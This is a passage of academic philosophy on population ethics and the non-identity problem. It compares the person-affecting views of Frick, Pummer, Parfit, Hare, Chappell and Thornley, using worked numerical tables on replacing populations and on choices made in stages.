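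His conditional reasons do not entail this principle. Suppose Clare has the child who will die at forty. She had a reason to make his life go as well as she could, and she may have done that. Her reason concerning the other child applied only if that child existed, and the child never does. Neither is a reason to compare how well she could have done by each child.

Frick tries to fill the gap by appealing to what we have reason to want. Once someone exists, he thinks, we have reason to hope that her life will be as good as any life could be, not just as good as her own could be. If it is mediocre, we have reason to regret this for her sake, even if nobody could have made it better. By having the happier child, a mother brings the world closer to what she would ideally want. But if she had no child, she would have no mediocre life to regret. If the regret counts against having the less happy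 child, it is hard to see why it should count only when the alternative is another child. Frick stipulates that the reason applies only if we create someone, which gives the verdicts he wants but doesn't explain them. He also says the standard of well-being has no upper limit, so there is no ideal life for the happier child to come closest to.

The Selection Requirement is therefore best understood as an additional principle. The promise example gives it only limited independent support. If you would keep the first promise well enough that the person had no complaint, it isn't obvious that you have a moral reason to make the other one.

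Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, doubts that standards for two different people are of the same kind in the sense Frick needs. Pummer thinks that if nothing can be said against creating the less happy person from any particular person's point of view, a narrow person-affecting view cannot support a requirement to create someone else instead. According to *Couldn't Be Happier* (2025), if we follow the intuition that we should create the better-off person, we compare future people only by their well-being, and so value them solely for it. This is awkward for Frick, because he criticizes total utilitarianism for treating people as interchangeable containers. Thornley, who counts Frick's theory among the wide views, objects to what such views imply about sequences of choices.

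### Suffering that requires and happiness that permits

Pummer tries to solve the non-identity problem without comparing standards across people. On his view, all reasons for or against an act depend on what particular individuals could say for or against it from their own self-interested points of view. He distinguishes two roles these reasons can play. If a boulder is about to crush a stranger and you can save him by pressing a button, you have a requiring reason to press it, and it would be wrong not to. If you could save him only by losing your legs, you would still have the requiring reason, but losing them would give you a permitting reason not to save him. An act is wrong when your requiring reasons on balance favor some alternative and you have no permitting reason strong enough to do the act instead.

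For creating people, Pummer makes three main claims:

- The suffering a life would contain gives us a requiring reason not to create it.
- The happiness a life would contain gives us no requiring reason to create it.
- The happiness a life would contain gives us a permitting reason to create it, but only so far as creating it brings about more happiness than the alternative would.

Suppose Amy would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering if we created her. Her suffering would give her a complaint against our creating her, even though her life would be well worth living. If we had only requiring reasons, we would have to avoid creating her or anyone else who would ever suffer. Her happiness makes it permissible to create her, but if we don't, there is no complaint, because she would never exist to make one.

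Suppose we could instead create Bobby, who would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering. Amy's happiness gives us no permitting reason to create her instead of Bobby, because he would be just as happy. The requiring reason based on her suffering therefore makes it wrong to create her. This explains why creating someone can be permissible when the alternative is to create nobody, but wrong when we could create someone better off.

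Matthew Hanser objected to a similar view of Elizabeth Harman's with a rescue case. If we can save only one of two strangers, it seems counterintuitive that we must save the one whose future would contain six months less suffering. Pummer replies that we have a strong requiring reason to save each stranger in particular, which can make it permissible to save either. We have no requiring reason to create Amy or Bobby in particular, so creating Amy can't be made permissible in the same way.

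Pummer's climate example, Carbon Policy, is a choice between cutting emissions and carrying on as usual. Cutting emissions would be slightly worse for each of the eight billion people alive now, but the trillions of people who live from two centuries on would be much better off than the different trillions who would otherwise have lived. Pummer thinks in reality the worse-off people would probably suffer more. If the case is a larger version of the choice between Amy and Bobby, it is wrong to carry on as usual.

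This conclusion holds only if the worse-off people don't have enough extra happiness to make creating them permissible, and if their suffering outweighs present people's complaints about the burden of the policy. Pummer leaves largely open how to weigh these reasons against our reasons to benefit existing people. His conclusion is plausible because the burden on each present person is slight and trillions of people would be affected later, but it needs a theory of how to add up complaints.

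### When the worse-off people have less joy

So far Pummer's view gives no reason against creating worse-off people who would suffer no more than the others. Parfit stipulated that the disease in Clare's case has no effects before it kills, so her child's shorter life need not contain any extra suffering. The longer life would probably contain more suffering in total because it is longer. Pummer needs another principle to explain why Clare ought to wait.

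He motivates it with a case in which pressing a button would stop an existing man, Fred, from breaking his toe, but would also create Amy, with her sixty happy years and six months of suffering. Pummer thinks we must press it. But six months of suffering is worse than a broken toe, so on balance our requiring reasons seem to favor not pressing. He concludes that Amy's happiness must both make it permissible to create her and cancel or weaken the reason against creating her, so that this reason no longer outweighs the reason to spare Fred's toe.

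According to his Silencing Principle, a person's suffering gives us a reason against creating her, and her happiness silences that reason to the extent that it gives us a permitting reason to create her instead of choosing the alternative. Suppose Amy would have forty years of happiness and Bobby sixty, and each would suffer for six months. Bobby's extra twenty years largely silence the reason against creating him. Amy has no extra happiness, so the reason against creating her keeps its full force. On balance, we have a requiring reason to create Bobby instead of Amy and no permitting reason to create Amy, so it is wrong to create her.

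If neither would suffer at all, Pummer thinks we may create either. He suspects that people who find this wrong are picturing an ordinary life with its usual troubles. They would have to imagine an Amy who is never in pain, frustrated or even bored, and who is content with a short life. He suggests that most people who accept neutrality would then lose the intuition that creating her is wrong.

Another response is that a life with too little happiness gives a person something to complain about even if she never suffers. Pummer counts *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (Aaron 2023) among the defences of views like this, which set a standard that a life can fall short of. Pummer objects that, on such views, it would be wrong to create a short enough life even if the alternative were to create nobody. He imagines that opening his fridge would somehow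 create a person, far away, who lives for one pleasant day and dies peacefully at sunset. Opening the fridge seems permissible to him.

If we divide welfare into joy and suffering, we can see what Frick and Pummer must say about replacing ten billion people at level 80 with ten billion others at level 30. The figures in the table are illustrative, and we assume that a person's welfare is her joy minus her suffering.

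| Why the replacements are worse off | Each original person | Each replacement | Frick | Pummer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More suffering | joy 90, suffering 10 | joy 90, suffering 60 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Less joy, equal suffering | joy 90, suffering 10 | joy 40, suffering 10 | Wrong | Wrong, given the Silencing Principle |
| Less joy, no suffering | joy 80, suffering 0 | joy 30, suffering 0 | Wrong | Permissible |

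Frick's verdict is the same in every case because the Selection Requirement compares levels of well-being, whatever mix of joy and suffering produces them. Pummer's three main claims rule out the swap only when the replacements suffer more. He needs the Silencing Principle to rule it out when they suffer the same amount but have less joy, and he says he is not wedded to that particular principle.

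The principle also makes his verdicts depend on suffering in a strange way. If Amy would have forty happy years and Bobby sixty, with no suffering in either life, we may create Amy. If we add one minute of suffering to each life, it becomes wrong to create her, because Bobby's extra happiness silences the reason against creating him that his minute of suffering provides, while nothing silences the corresponding reason against creating Amy. Even if we doubt our intuitions about lives without suffering, it is hard to believe that adding the same minute of pain to both lives could make this difference.

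The requirement to choose Bobby is also never stronger than the reason against Amy's suffering, no matter how much happier he would be. In the version of the swap with equal suffering, each replacement has 50 units less joy, but the strength of our reason to avoid the swap depends on each replacement's 10 units of suffering. If those lives contained very little suffering, a small loss to present people could outweigh that reason.

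### Populations of different sizes

Neither theory has a complete rule for comparing populations of different sizes. Frick states the Selection Requirement for a choice between creating one person and creating another. Extending it to two groups of ten billion is easy when everyone in one group would be better off than everyone in the other, because it doesn't matter whom we compare with whom.

Suppose instead that a hundred billion people would live at level 30. On Frick's view, their good lives give us no reason to create them. If we treat the ninety billion extra people as neutral, the reason against creating worse-off people remains, and the swap is wrong. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong to create a hundred billion people, or a trillion, at level 79. But this goes beyond what Frick says, since his requirement applies when all else is equal, and someone could deny that all else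 is equal when one population is ten times larger.

Adding up the regret that Frick describes doesn't give us a better rule. Suppose an ideal life would be at level 100. Ten billion people at level 80 would then fall short by a total of 200 billion, and a hundred billion people at level 90 by 1,000 billion. We would have to prefer the smaller population even though everyone in the larger one would be better off. Frick therefore has to compare how well people live rather than add up their shortfalls, and he needs a further rule for populations in which some people are better off than others.

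Frick also mentions weaker forms of neutrality that his defense could support. On one, we have some reason to create people with good lives, but much less than we have to benefit existing people. On another, we have such a reason only when their lives would be good enough. Either could allow ninety billion additional people at level 79 to outweigh a one-point drop in each person's quality of life. But the additional people's happiness would then give us a reason to create them, which strict neutrality rules out.

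Pummer says it may not be obvious how to extend his view to groups of very different sizes. He thinks numbers matter. If an act were very likely to result in 10<sup>20</sup> happy people existing, he finds it plausible that we could permissibly do it even if it meant failing to save a hundred existing people. But he doubts that benefits to different people add up without limit. He thinks it would be wrong to create someone who suffers for sixty years as a side effect of creating any number of people who are only marginally happy.

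With a hundred billion people at level 30, each with 40 units of joy and 10 of suffering, total suffering would be ten times that of the original population, and total joy more than four times. We would have requiring reasons against the swap and a permitting reason in favor of it. With a hundred billion people at level 79, each with 89 units of joy and 10 of suffering, total suffering would be the same as at level 30, but total joy would be almost ten times that of the original population. The case for permitting the swap is therefore stronger. We can't determine from Pummer's claims whether the permitting reason is strong enough in either case. If nobody in either population would suffer, we would have no requiring reasons, and both swaps would be permissible.

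Silencing makes the extension harder. In another of Pummer's cases, investing in vaccines means that future people die at sixty instead of different people dying at forty. He supposes that each shorter life would contain forty years of happiness and six months of suffering, and each longer life sixty years of happiness and nine months of suffering. The investment is required only if twenty extra years of happiness silence more than three months of suffering.

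Suppose we must create either one person or two, each with sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering. If we add up happiness across people, the pair have sixty extra years. At the rate that the vaccine case needs, those years silence more than nine of the pair's twelve months of suffering, leaving less than three months to count against creating them. The full six months still count against creating the single person. So we would have to create the pair, although neither would be better off than the single person. We would still be free to create nobody if that were an option, but Pummer is unlikely to welcome a requirement to create the pair, since he denies that we must ever create people just because they would be happy.

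Pummer could avoid this result by letting a person's happiness silence the reason against creating her only if she would be happier than the person we compare her with. But if we then compare ten billion of the people at level 79 with the original ten billion, each has slightly less joy and the same suffering, so there is a reason against the swap that their happiness can't silence. The other ninety billion have no counterparts in the original population, and he would still have to say how much their happiness permits.

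## Whether these views differ from the total view

Frick and Pummer still need a rule for comparing populations of different sizes, and so do people who accept de dicto duties. The simplest rule is to add up everyone's welfare. But if we adopt it, we may end up back at the total view.

### Two kinds of collapse

A person-affecting position can lose its distinctiveness in two ways. It can rank outcomes exactly as the total view does, which is a collapse in ranking. It can also rank them differently but for a reason no longer related to what is good or bad for people, which is a collapse in rationale. A concern for average welfare in itself is an example of the second, because an average is not something anyone receives.

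The Wide Collective Principle ranks outcomes as the total view does if a person's existential benefit is as large as her lifetime welfare. The sum of benefits in an outcome then equals the sum of welfare in it, however many people there are and however unequal they are. Parfit took the principle to restate the total view in person-affecting terms. But its rationale still concerns people, as it counts a larger total as better because people receive more.

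How much this matters depends partly on what we mean by "person-affecting". Some philosophers apply the label to any view on which one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for someone. Thornley notes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that the total view then qualifies, provided that existing can be better for a person than never existing. If we count never existing as zero, an outcome with a higher total must be better for at least one person, because a sum can't rise unless one of the numbers in it does.

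People who deny that existing can be better for anyone have the opposite difficulty. Thornley observes that they cannot easily combine the person-affecting restriction with a requirement to create the happier of two possible people. On their view, creating the happier person is not better for anyone than creating the other, so they risk leaving the requirement without a person-affecting rationale.

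The remaining positions run this risk to different degrees. De dicto duties give the total view's ranking if we add up the welfare of everyone who fills a role. If we average it instead, we rank outcomes by something nobody receives. The Harm Minimizing View ranks outcomes differently from the total view, but its rationale is only as good as the claim that one person's life can set the standard for a stranger's. Frick's Selection Requirement favors the happier of two possible people even though neither would have a complaint. Pummer's three main claims avoid the risk better, because the reason not to create Amy comes from her own suffering. He loses some of this advantage with the Silencing Principle, which makes the weight of her suffering depend partly on a comparison with Bobby's happiness.

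### The verdicts side by side

The table shows what each position implies about replacing ten billion people at level 80. Some positions rank outcomes and others concern what we may do, so "worse" and "wrong" are not interchangeable.

| Position | 10 billion others at 30 | 100 billion others at 30 | 100 billion others at 79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Worse | Better | Better |
| Wide Collective Principle, alone | Worse | Better | Better |
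| Wide Dual Principle | Worse | Depends on the weights | Plausibly better |
| De dicto duties | Worse | Depends on the rule about numbers | Depends on the rule about numbers |
| Frick's Selection Requirement | Wrong | Wrong, if extra people are neutral | Wrong, if extra people are neutral |
| Pummer's view | Wrong if the replacements suffer more | Permissible if nobody suffers, otherwise unsettled | Permissible if nobody suffers, otherwise unsettled |
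| Harm Minimizing View | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The positions differ mainly in how much weight they give to the good lives of additional people. The total view and the Collective Principle count these lives in full. The Dual Principle also counts them in full towards the benefit to all, but then weighs that benefit against the benefit to each person. The Harm Minimizing View gives them no weight, so it differs most from the total view.

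A view is not better simply because it differs from the total view. Thornley relays a case in which everyone now alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but nobody will be born after them unless I scratch my finger, which would hurt a little. If only welfare matters, the Harm Minimizing View forbids me to scratch it, because scratching would leave me slightly below my peak welfare, while not scratching would leave nobody below theirs.

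### What the weights can do

If we compare outcomes by ratios, as Masny suggests, we can write the Dual Principle as a formula, at least when everyone in a population lives equally well. Suppose *N* people live at level *w*. The benefit to all is *N* × *w*, and the benefit to each is *w*. One simple way to combine them is to raise the benefit to each to some power *k* and multiply, so that the better outcome is the one with the higher value of

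*N* × *w* × *w*<sup>*k*</sup> = *N* × *w*<sup>1+*k*</sup>

When *k* is zero, this is the total view. When *k* is 1, the two ratios count equally. As *k* rises, the quality of each life matters more relative to the number of lives.

Parfit's preference for a million people at level 1,000 over a hundred billion at level 1 requires *k* to be greater than two-thirds. To condemn the swap for a hundred billion people at level 30, *k* must be greater than about 1.35. The swap for a hundred billion people at level 79 remains an improvement until *k* reaches about 182. So any weight between about 1.35 and 182 lets us reject the swap at level 30 and accept the one at level 79. This is an advantage of the Dual Principle, since neither the total view nor the Harm Minimizing View can separate these cases. But like Masny's rules, the Dual Principle still differs from the total view only in degree.

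### When some people are better off than others

On its own, the Individual Principle has the faults of the average view, which treats ten million people in agony as a better outcome than ten people who suffer for a day longer. The Dual Principle avoids this as long as everyone in a population is equally well off.

It does less well when welfare is unequal. If we take the benefit to each person to be the average and keep the same formula, adding one person to a very large population improves the outcome only if her welfare is above *k*/(1+*k*) of the existing average. This threshold is zero on the total view and the average itself on the average view. When the two ratios count equally, the threshold is half the average.

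If ten billion people live at level 80 and the threshold is 40, adding someone at level 30 makes the outcome worse, although her life is good and nobody else loses anything. The threshold also explains why Masny found that adding one terrible life could be better than adding several good ones. Eleven people at level 30 fall short of it by 110 altogether. One person at level −60 falls short by only 100, so creating her is better than creating the eleven.

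The threshold also depends on people whom the choice doesn't affect. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, and historians discover that our ancestors were much worse off than we thought, then the average is lower than we thought, and some births that seemed to make things worse actually make them better. The difference can't come from what those births do for the children or for anyone else, so the rationale fails.

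A defender could instead take the words "each person" literally. When we add someone at level 30, the original people still receive 80, so it is false that each of them receives less. The Individual Principle then has no implication, and the ranking depends on the Collective Principle. But when we compare real populations, some members of the better-off one are almost always worse off than some members of the other. If the Individual Principle applied only when there was no such overlap, it would hardly ever apply, and the Dual Principle would nearly always agree with the total view. With unequal populations, then, the averaging version loses its distinct rationale, while the literal version almost always gives the same rankings as the total view. Parfit's principle seems unable to avoid both results without a further account of what it is to benefit each person more.

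### The argument by successive additions

Even where the Dual Principle does not directly imply the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit conceded that half of it might help to establish that conclusion. If it is always in one way better for more people to receive a greater total, this could be a premise in what he called "more complicated and forceful arguments". He did not set any of them out. A well-known one is Michael Huemer's Benign Addition Argument, which Thornley traces back to the Mere-Addition Paradox. We can construct an example as follows:

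| Outcome | Who exists | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 80 | 800 billion |
| A+ | The same 10 billion at 81, and 10 billion others at 20 | 1,010 billion |
| B | The same 20 billion, all at 51 | 1,020 billion |
| B+ | The same 20 billion at 52, and 20 billion others at 10 | 1,240 billion |
| C | The same 40 billion, all at 32 | 1,280 billion |

The move from A to A+ is better for everyone in A and adds only people whose lives are worth living. The move from A+ to B raises total and average welfare and removes all inequality. So each move seems to be an improvement. Repeating these moves can produce an enormous population with lives barely worth living. If "better than" is transitive, as Parfit believed, that population is better than A.

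On the Dual Principle, the equalizing moves are better in both ways, so anyone who wants to stop the sequence must object to an addition. The averaging version allows this objection. If the two ratios count equally, A+ is worse than A because its average is only 50.5. But then we would have to say that a change is worse even though it makes ten billion people better off and gives ten billion others good lives. On the literal reading, we have no objection to the addition.

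Parfit replies that the wide principle would be only one of our beliefs, alongside his belief that no total makes up for a great loss of quality. This second belief would rule out the final outcome, but it doesn't show which move was a mistake. We can also make the moves so small that no single round involves a great loss of quality. For example, if ten people at level 80 rise to 81 and one newcomer joins them at 60, we can then put all eleven at 79.5, which again raises both the total and the average.

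Parfit also admitted that, in rejecting the Collective Principle earlier, he had mistakenly dismissed a strong argument merely because its conclusion was implausible. His belief about quality would repeat this mistake unless it had independent support. For support, he offers an Analogous Conclusion, on which it would be better to replace many people whose lives are barely worth living with far fewer people, if their quality of life were high enough. Few people find this repugnant, but the total view also implies it, as does the formula above whatever the value of *k*. Accepting it therefore gives us no reason to deny that a large enough gain in numbers could make up for a loss of quality.

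Parfit can't use the Harm Minimizing View's solution to the Mere-Addition Paradox, because he denied that the goodness of an outcome depends on what else we could choose.

### From particular people to better-off populations

Hare approaches the matter from the other side in *The Limits of Kindness*. Parfit relied on existential benefits to condemn Clare's choice. Hare argues that anyone who cares only about what is better for particular people, and whose preferences are consistent, should already want Clare to wait. His argument has three assumptions:

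1. *Minimal benevolence.* Other things equal, a decent person prefers one outcome to another if the same people exist in both and it is better for some of them and worse for none.
2. *Transitivity.* If a rational person prefers one outcome to a second, and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third.
3. *Essence is not perfectly fragile.* Anyone could have been very slightly different in any respect.

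Imagine a row of 1,001 possible worlds, of the kind Hare calls a morphing sequence. In the first, Clare has the boy who dies at forty, and in the last she has the healthy child who lives to eighty. With each step, her child is slightly more like the healthy one and lives about two weeks longer. By the third assumption, neighboring worlds contain the same child, or at least close counterparts. So each step makes the outcome better for somebody, and a decent person prefers each world to the one before it. By transitivity, a decent person prefers the last world to the first, although no child exists in both.

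The argument extends to whole populations. Suppose we can pair the people in two outcomes, one to one, so that some people in the first are better off than their partners and none are worse off. Then we can morph each person into her partner, and we ought to prefer the first outcome. Hare calls this preference anonymous benevolence. Someone who has it would oppose replacing ten billion people at level 80 with ten billion at level 30. It doesn't apply to the other two swaps, because most of the larger population would have no partners.

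Anonymous benevolence differs from the total view even when numbers are equal. Hare's *The ethics of morphing* (2009) uses such sequences to defend weighing one person's benefits against another's costs, but the sequences don't cover every trade of this kind. Suppose one person is at level 10 and another at 5. If the first falls to 5 and the second rises to 12, we should prefer the change, because we can match 10 with 12 and 5 with 5. If both would be at level 8 instead, the total also rises, but whoever we match with the person at level 10 is worse off than that person was. Ralf Bader's same-number utilitarianism, as Thornley describes it, goes further by ranking populations of the same size by total welfare, but it treats populations of different sizes as incomparable.

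Meacham had to explain why one person's life should be measured against a stranger's. Hare compares each person only with someone so similar that she could have been that person, and relies on transitivity to compare people who are less alike. But Clare's having the healthy child rather than the other still isn't better for anyone. The reason to prefer it is that any other preference would conflict with a long series of preferences, each held for some child's sake.

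Harman (2015) accepts Hare's conclusion in an ordinary non-identity case but worries that the argument proves too much. The same reasoning implies that if you could either have a healthy child now or wait and have one with some special advantage, it would be indecent not to wait. This is a fair objection to Hare, but it applies equally to any view that requires us to create the better-off of two people.

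Harman also mentions two limits that Hare accepts. If we know a great deal about two people, their quality of life may be on a par, meaning that neither is better off but they aren't equally well off, and we may then be unable to find a sequence that improves at every step. The argument also fails if there are infinitely many people. Suppose an endless line of people has one half at level 1 and the other half at level 2. If we pair everyone with the next person along, one person's partner is better off and nobody's is worse off, so the argument would imply that the world is better than itself.

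### The point at which Jack disappears

Chappell (2011), in *Personal Concern and Chains of Counterparts*, argues that a loving parent can reject one of Hare's steps. Suppose Jack is your disabled son, and a morphing sequence leads from him to Jill, who is better off. One world in the sequence is the last to contain a counterpart of Jack. You would prefer this world to the actual one, for Jack's sake. But the next world contains a slightly happier child who isn't Jack, and it seems reasonable not to prefer that world. Otherwise, decency would require us to wish that better-off people existed in place of those we love.

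Hare replied in a comment on Chappell's post by distinguishing two attitudes. Jack's mother *wishfully* favors a world that contains Jack, because she wants it to be actual rather than a world without him. Suppose she stopped believing that Jack exists and learned only that one of the two worlds is actual. If she would then hope for the happier child, and would choose that child's world if she could, she *actively* favors the next world. Hare thinks that a minimally benevolent parent actively favors each world over the one before, and that active favoring is transitive. So if Jack's mother had to choose between Jack and Jill without knowing which world was actual, she would choose Jill, though she can still celebrate Jack's birthday and be glad that she had him.

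Chappell found the case for each step convincing but doubted that active favoring is transitive. *Option-Dependent Preferences* (2011) describes four buttons. The first produces Jack, the second a better-off counterpart of Jack, the third a better-off counterpart of that second child, and the fourth Jill, a better-off counterpart of the third child. If all four buttons are available, we ought to press the fourth, because each of the others is worse for some child than the next button would be. If only the first and fourth are available, we may press either, because neither child would be better off under the other button.

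This conflicts with Hare's principle that removing an option we wouldn't choose should not change what we choose. Chappell answers that the middle buttons are relevant even if nobody presses them, because they give us more possible children to consider. The answer is consistent, but it means that Clare would be free to conceive now if she had only two possible children, and would have to wait if a clinic offered her a long series of intermediate embryos, none of which she wanted.

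*Rationality and the Rooted Amnesiac* (2014), also by Chappell, tests the idea of active favoring. Amy loves her deaf son Dale, and a demon tells her there is an even chance that her memories of him are false and she has been raising a happier boy, Hamish. Chappell thinks she may reasonably hope that Dale is real, because her apparent memories still give her grounds for attachment to him. Chappell is less sure about a version in which Amy has lost all her memories but still prefers a deaf child, and tentatively concludes that her preference is irrational but excusable.

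Hare also restates the argument for people who reject counterpart theory. Suppose Janus is halfway between Jack and Jill. If Jack is actual, he could have been Janus but not Jill, so his parents might say they have no reason to prefer Jill to Janus. Hare replies that rational preferences depend only on the qualitative features of outcomes, not on which individuals have them. *Anti-Haecceitism and Personal Concerns* (2011) gives Chappell's counterexample. In a perfectly symmetrical universe, someone will torture either your child or the child's exact double. You can care very much which one it is, although the outcomes are qualitatively the same.

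The objections that appeal to love and memory have little force when we compare future populations, because nobody is attached to any of the ten billion people who might live at level 30 or the ten billion who might live at level 80. The remaining objection is that the intermediate worlds are not available to us, and we can rely on it only if we let our duties depend on options we would never take. Those who won't let their duties depend on such options have a good argument, based only on concern for particular people, against replacing a population with a worse-off one of the same size.

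### A person who divides in two

Morphing gradually turns one possible person into another, while Thornley considers a case in which one person becomes two. A surgeon can split Anna's brain and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would each have all her psychological features, and her stream of consciousness would continue unbroken into both. In the table, Anna's figures cover her life until the split or, if there is no split, until her death.

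| | No Split | Split B | Split C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Lefty | never exists | 90 | 60 |
| Righty | never exists | 10 | 60 |

Thornley argues that Split C is better for Anna than No Split. If only Lefty survived the operation, at level 90, this would be better for her than No Split, since she is connected to Lefty in every way that could matter. Split B adds Righty, whose life is also worth living. It is hard to see how this could be worse for Anna, since she would have no reason to want the surgeon to prevent Righty's survival. Split C has higher total and average welfare than Split B and is more equal, so it is better for her than Split B.

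Most person-affecting views treat some people as "extra", meaning that their good lives don't count in the same way as others'. If Lefty and Righty are both extra, we compare Anna's 80 with her 10 and disregard the rest. Views on which new happy lives never justify making existing people worse off then require No Split, and more permissive views allow it. We can't say that only one of them is extra, because the two halves of the brain may be exactly alike. If we count each at half weight, Split C is worth 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, which is less than 80. On all these answers we may, or must, choose the outcome that is worse for Anna, even though Lefty and Righty would both have good lives. Thornley thinks a view with this result hardly deserves to be called person-affecting.

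The remaining answer is that neither is extra. Split C is then worth 130, and we ought to split Anna. But then we have to count new branches of a person's life as the total view counts new people. If everyone could either live at level 80 or divide at birth into eighty-one people at level 1, we would have to choose division. Thornley calls this Repugnant Fission and finds it about as hard to accept as the corresponding conclusion about creating people. We might also have to split a happy person rather than relieve someone else's suffering.

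A defender can say that division, unlike the creation of strangers, is better for the original people. Thornley replies that we must also consider the resulting people, each of whom has a mediocre life and is connected, in every way that matters, to someone who would have had a wonderful one. This reply isn't decisive. If eighty-one poor branches are better for Anna than one excellent life, that is a surprising fact about her interests, and it doesn't show that we have stopped caring about people. If they aren't better for her, we need a different way of adding up branches, but Thornley points out that impersonal views could use the same method to avoid their own versions of the problem. The dilemma therefore does more to remove an advantage of person-affecting views than to prove them false.

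Thornley defines wide views as those that use counterparts to extend a person's identity across outcomes, and Meacham's view is the clearest example. Meacham's conditions match Anna with herself and give Lefty and Righty no counterparts in No Split. Split C therefore leaves Anna 70 below her peak, so the view forbids it. If we instead count the welfare of both branches as Anna's own, No Split leaves her 50 below her peak and the view requires her to divide, so the dilemma applies to Meacham's view in full.

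Frick faces a similar choice, though Thornley doesn't discuss Frick's theory in these terms. On that theory, if Lefty and Righty are new people, their happiness gives us no reason to split Anna. If they aren't, it gives us the same kind of reason as any other benefit to her. On some views, including Pummer's, the happiness of new people can make it permissible to leave existing people somewhat worse off. Pummer's view may therefore permit the split even if Lefty and Righty are new people, but it doesn't require it, though the split seems better for Anna and good for everyone else.

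Parfit's principle treats nobody as extra, so Thornley's argument isn't aimed at it. The Collective Principle favors Split C, with a total benefit of 130, over No Split, with 80. The Dual Principle also depends on how many people receive the benefits. If Split C has three recipients, their average benefit is about 43, and with equal weights No Split is better. If Anna is the only recipient, she gets 130 and Split C is better.

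Parfit thought that questions like whether Anna is Lefty, Righty, both or neither can be empty. Once we know how the halves of her brain are connected to her earlier life, there may be no further fact about which answer is correct. Thornley has some sympathy with the argument that our obligations can't depend on the answer to an empty question. If that argument is right, we have a reason to doubt the Individual Principle, which is the only part of Parfit's view that separates it from the total view.

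## Choices made in stages, and the narrow alternative

A theory of what we may do has to cover sequences of decisions as well as single choices. Thornley argues that wide views cannot do this acceptably, and that narrow views fail when we add a third option to a choice between two possible people. If both objections succeed, we have to reject neutrality, and we ought to create people with good lives whenever all else is equal.

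### One choice or two

In the case Thornley calls One-Shot Non-Identity, we must create either Amy at level 1 or Bobby at level 100. Wide views require us to create Bobby. But if our only choice is whether to create Amy, neutrality permits us to create her or not, and the same is true of Bobby. In Two-Shot Non-Identity, we first decide whether to create Amy and then, once that decision is final, whether to create Bobby.

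Suppose we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby. Neutrality seems to allow each decision, but together they leave us with Amy at level 1 and no Bobby, which is the result wide views forbid in One-Shot Non-Identity.

A *permissive* wide view always allows this sequence. One drawback is that many ordinary non-identity cases have two stages. A girl who has a child at fourteen can usually have another at twenty-one. If she has a child at fourteen and later decides against another, she does nothing wrong on a permissive view, although Parfit's example of such a girl is one of the cases that made people want a wide view.

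Thornley's main objection involves two levers. If we pull the left lever, Amy will exist. Bobby will exist unless we pull the right lever. We decide about the left lever first. A permissive view allows us to pull the left lever and then the right one. If someone ties the levers together, we can only pull both or leave both alone. We are then choosing between Amy and Bobby, and a wide view forbids us to pull both. But pulling both has the same effects on the same two people whether or not the levers are tied, so it is hard to see why tying them should make it wrong.

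A *restrictive* wide view never allows us to create Amy and then decline to create Bobby. Thornley imagines a friend who asks us whether to have a child. We would expect to discuss how well the child would live and how others would fare. On a restrictive view, we would also have to ask about opportunities our friend took or turned down long ago. If she already has a child who lives less well than the new one would, she must have the new one. If she once decided against a child who would have lived even better, she must not have the new one, however wonderful its life would be. People who accept neutrality want to leave such decisions to her.

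An *intermediate* wide view permits the sequence in some circumstances. It might forbid declining to create Bobby only if we foresaw, when we created Amy, that we would be able to create him, or only if we already intended not to. Either condition permits a parent to decline a second opportunity that comes as a surprise. But Thornley doubts that intentions affect whether an act is permissible, as opposed to whether the agent deserves blame. Philosophers who think they do usually have good or bad intentions in mind, and an intention not to have another child seems to be neither.

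Thornley then offers a proof that no intermediate view avoids the difficulty altogether. It starts from the assumptions that some wide view is true and that neither tying the levers together nor our past choices affect what is permissible.

1. When a rope joins the levers, it is wrong to pull both, because every wide view requires us to create Bobby instead of Amy.
2. Since the rope makes no difference, it is also wrong to pull both levers when they are separate.
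3. So if we have already pulled the left lever, it is wrong to pull the right one.
4. Since past choices make no difference, it is wrong to pull the right lever even if we never pulled the left one.
5. To pull the right lever is to decline to create Bobby. So we are required to create him.

This contradicts neutrality, which every wide view includes, so a defender must say that permissibility depends on the rope or on the past. In the abstract of a revised version, Thornley presents the problem for wide views as a trilemma, like the one for narrow views.

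### For whose sake must we create Bobby?

Promises and debts give us duties that depend on the past, so it may not seem so bad if the duty to create Bobby does too. But promises and debts are owed to someone, and Thornley asks for whose sake we must create Bobby once we have created Amy. It can't be for Amy's sake, since she will live at level 1 whatever we decide. If it is for Bobby's sake, the same reason would require us to create him even if Amy had never existed. If it is for nobody's sake, the reason would still apply without Amy, and the duty begins to look impersonal.

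The usual explanations of why we should create Bobby in One-Shot Non-Identity don't give us a reason to create him once Amy exists. Thornley mentions Woodward, who thought that creating the worse-off person violates her rights, and Shiffrin, who thought that it wrongly imposes harm on her in order to benefit her. On either view, creating Bobby now would not undo anything we did to Amy. Frick's Selection Requirement doesn't apply either, because it covers choices between two possible people, and Amy already exists.

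Thornley says the same about duties de dicto, but here a defender could try comparing "her children" by their average welfare. Having Bobby as well as Amy would then raise the average from 1 to 50.5. If she has no children, there is no average to raise, so the comparison gives her no reason to have Bobby. This would explain why the past matters. However, the duty would then depend on an average that neither child receives, and it would count against having a child at level 60 after one at level 80, so few people drawn to person-affecting views will want to explain it this way.

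### Replies on behalf of wide views

Thornley credits one reply to the philosopher Olle Risberg. Besides stopping us from pulling the levers one at a time, the rope removes the option of creating both people and the option of creating neither. Perhaps we may create only Amy when those options are available, but not when Bobby is the only alternative.

Thornley answers with a case where we make a single choice among four buttons, which create Amy alone, Bobby alone, both, or neither. Risberg's proposal permits creating Amy alone. The definition of a wide view does not strictly exclude this, since it covers only cases where we must create one of the two. But anyone who thinks we should choose Bobby over Amy in those cases is likely to think it wrong to create Amy alone when we could have created Bobby alone.

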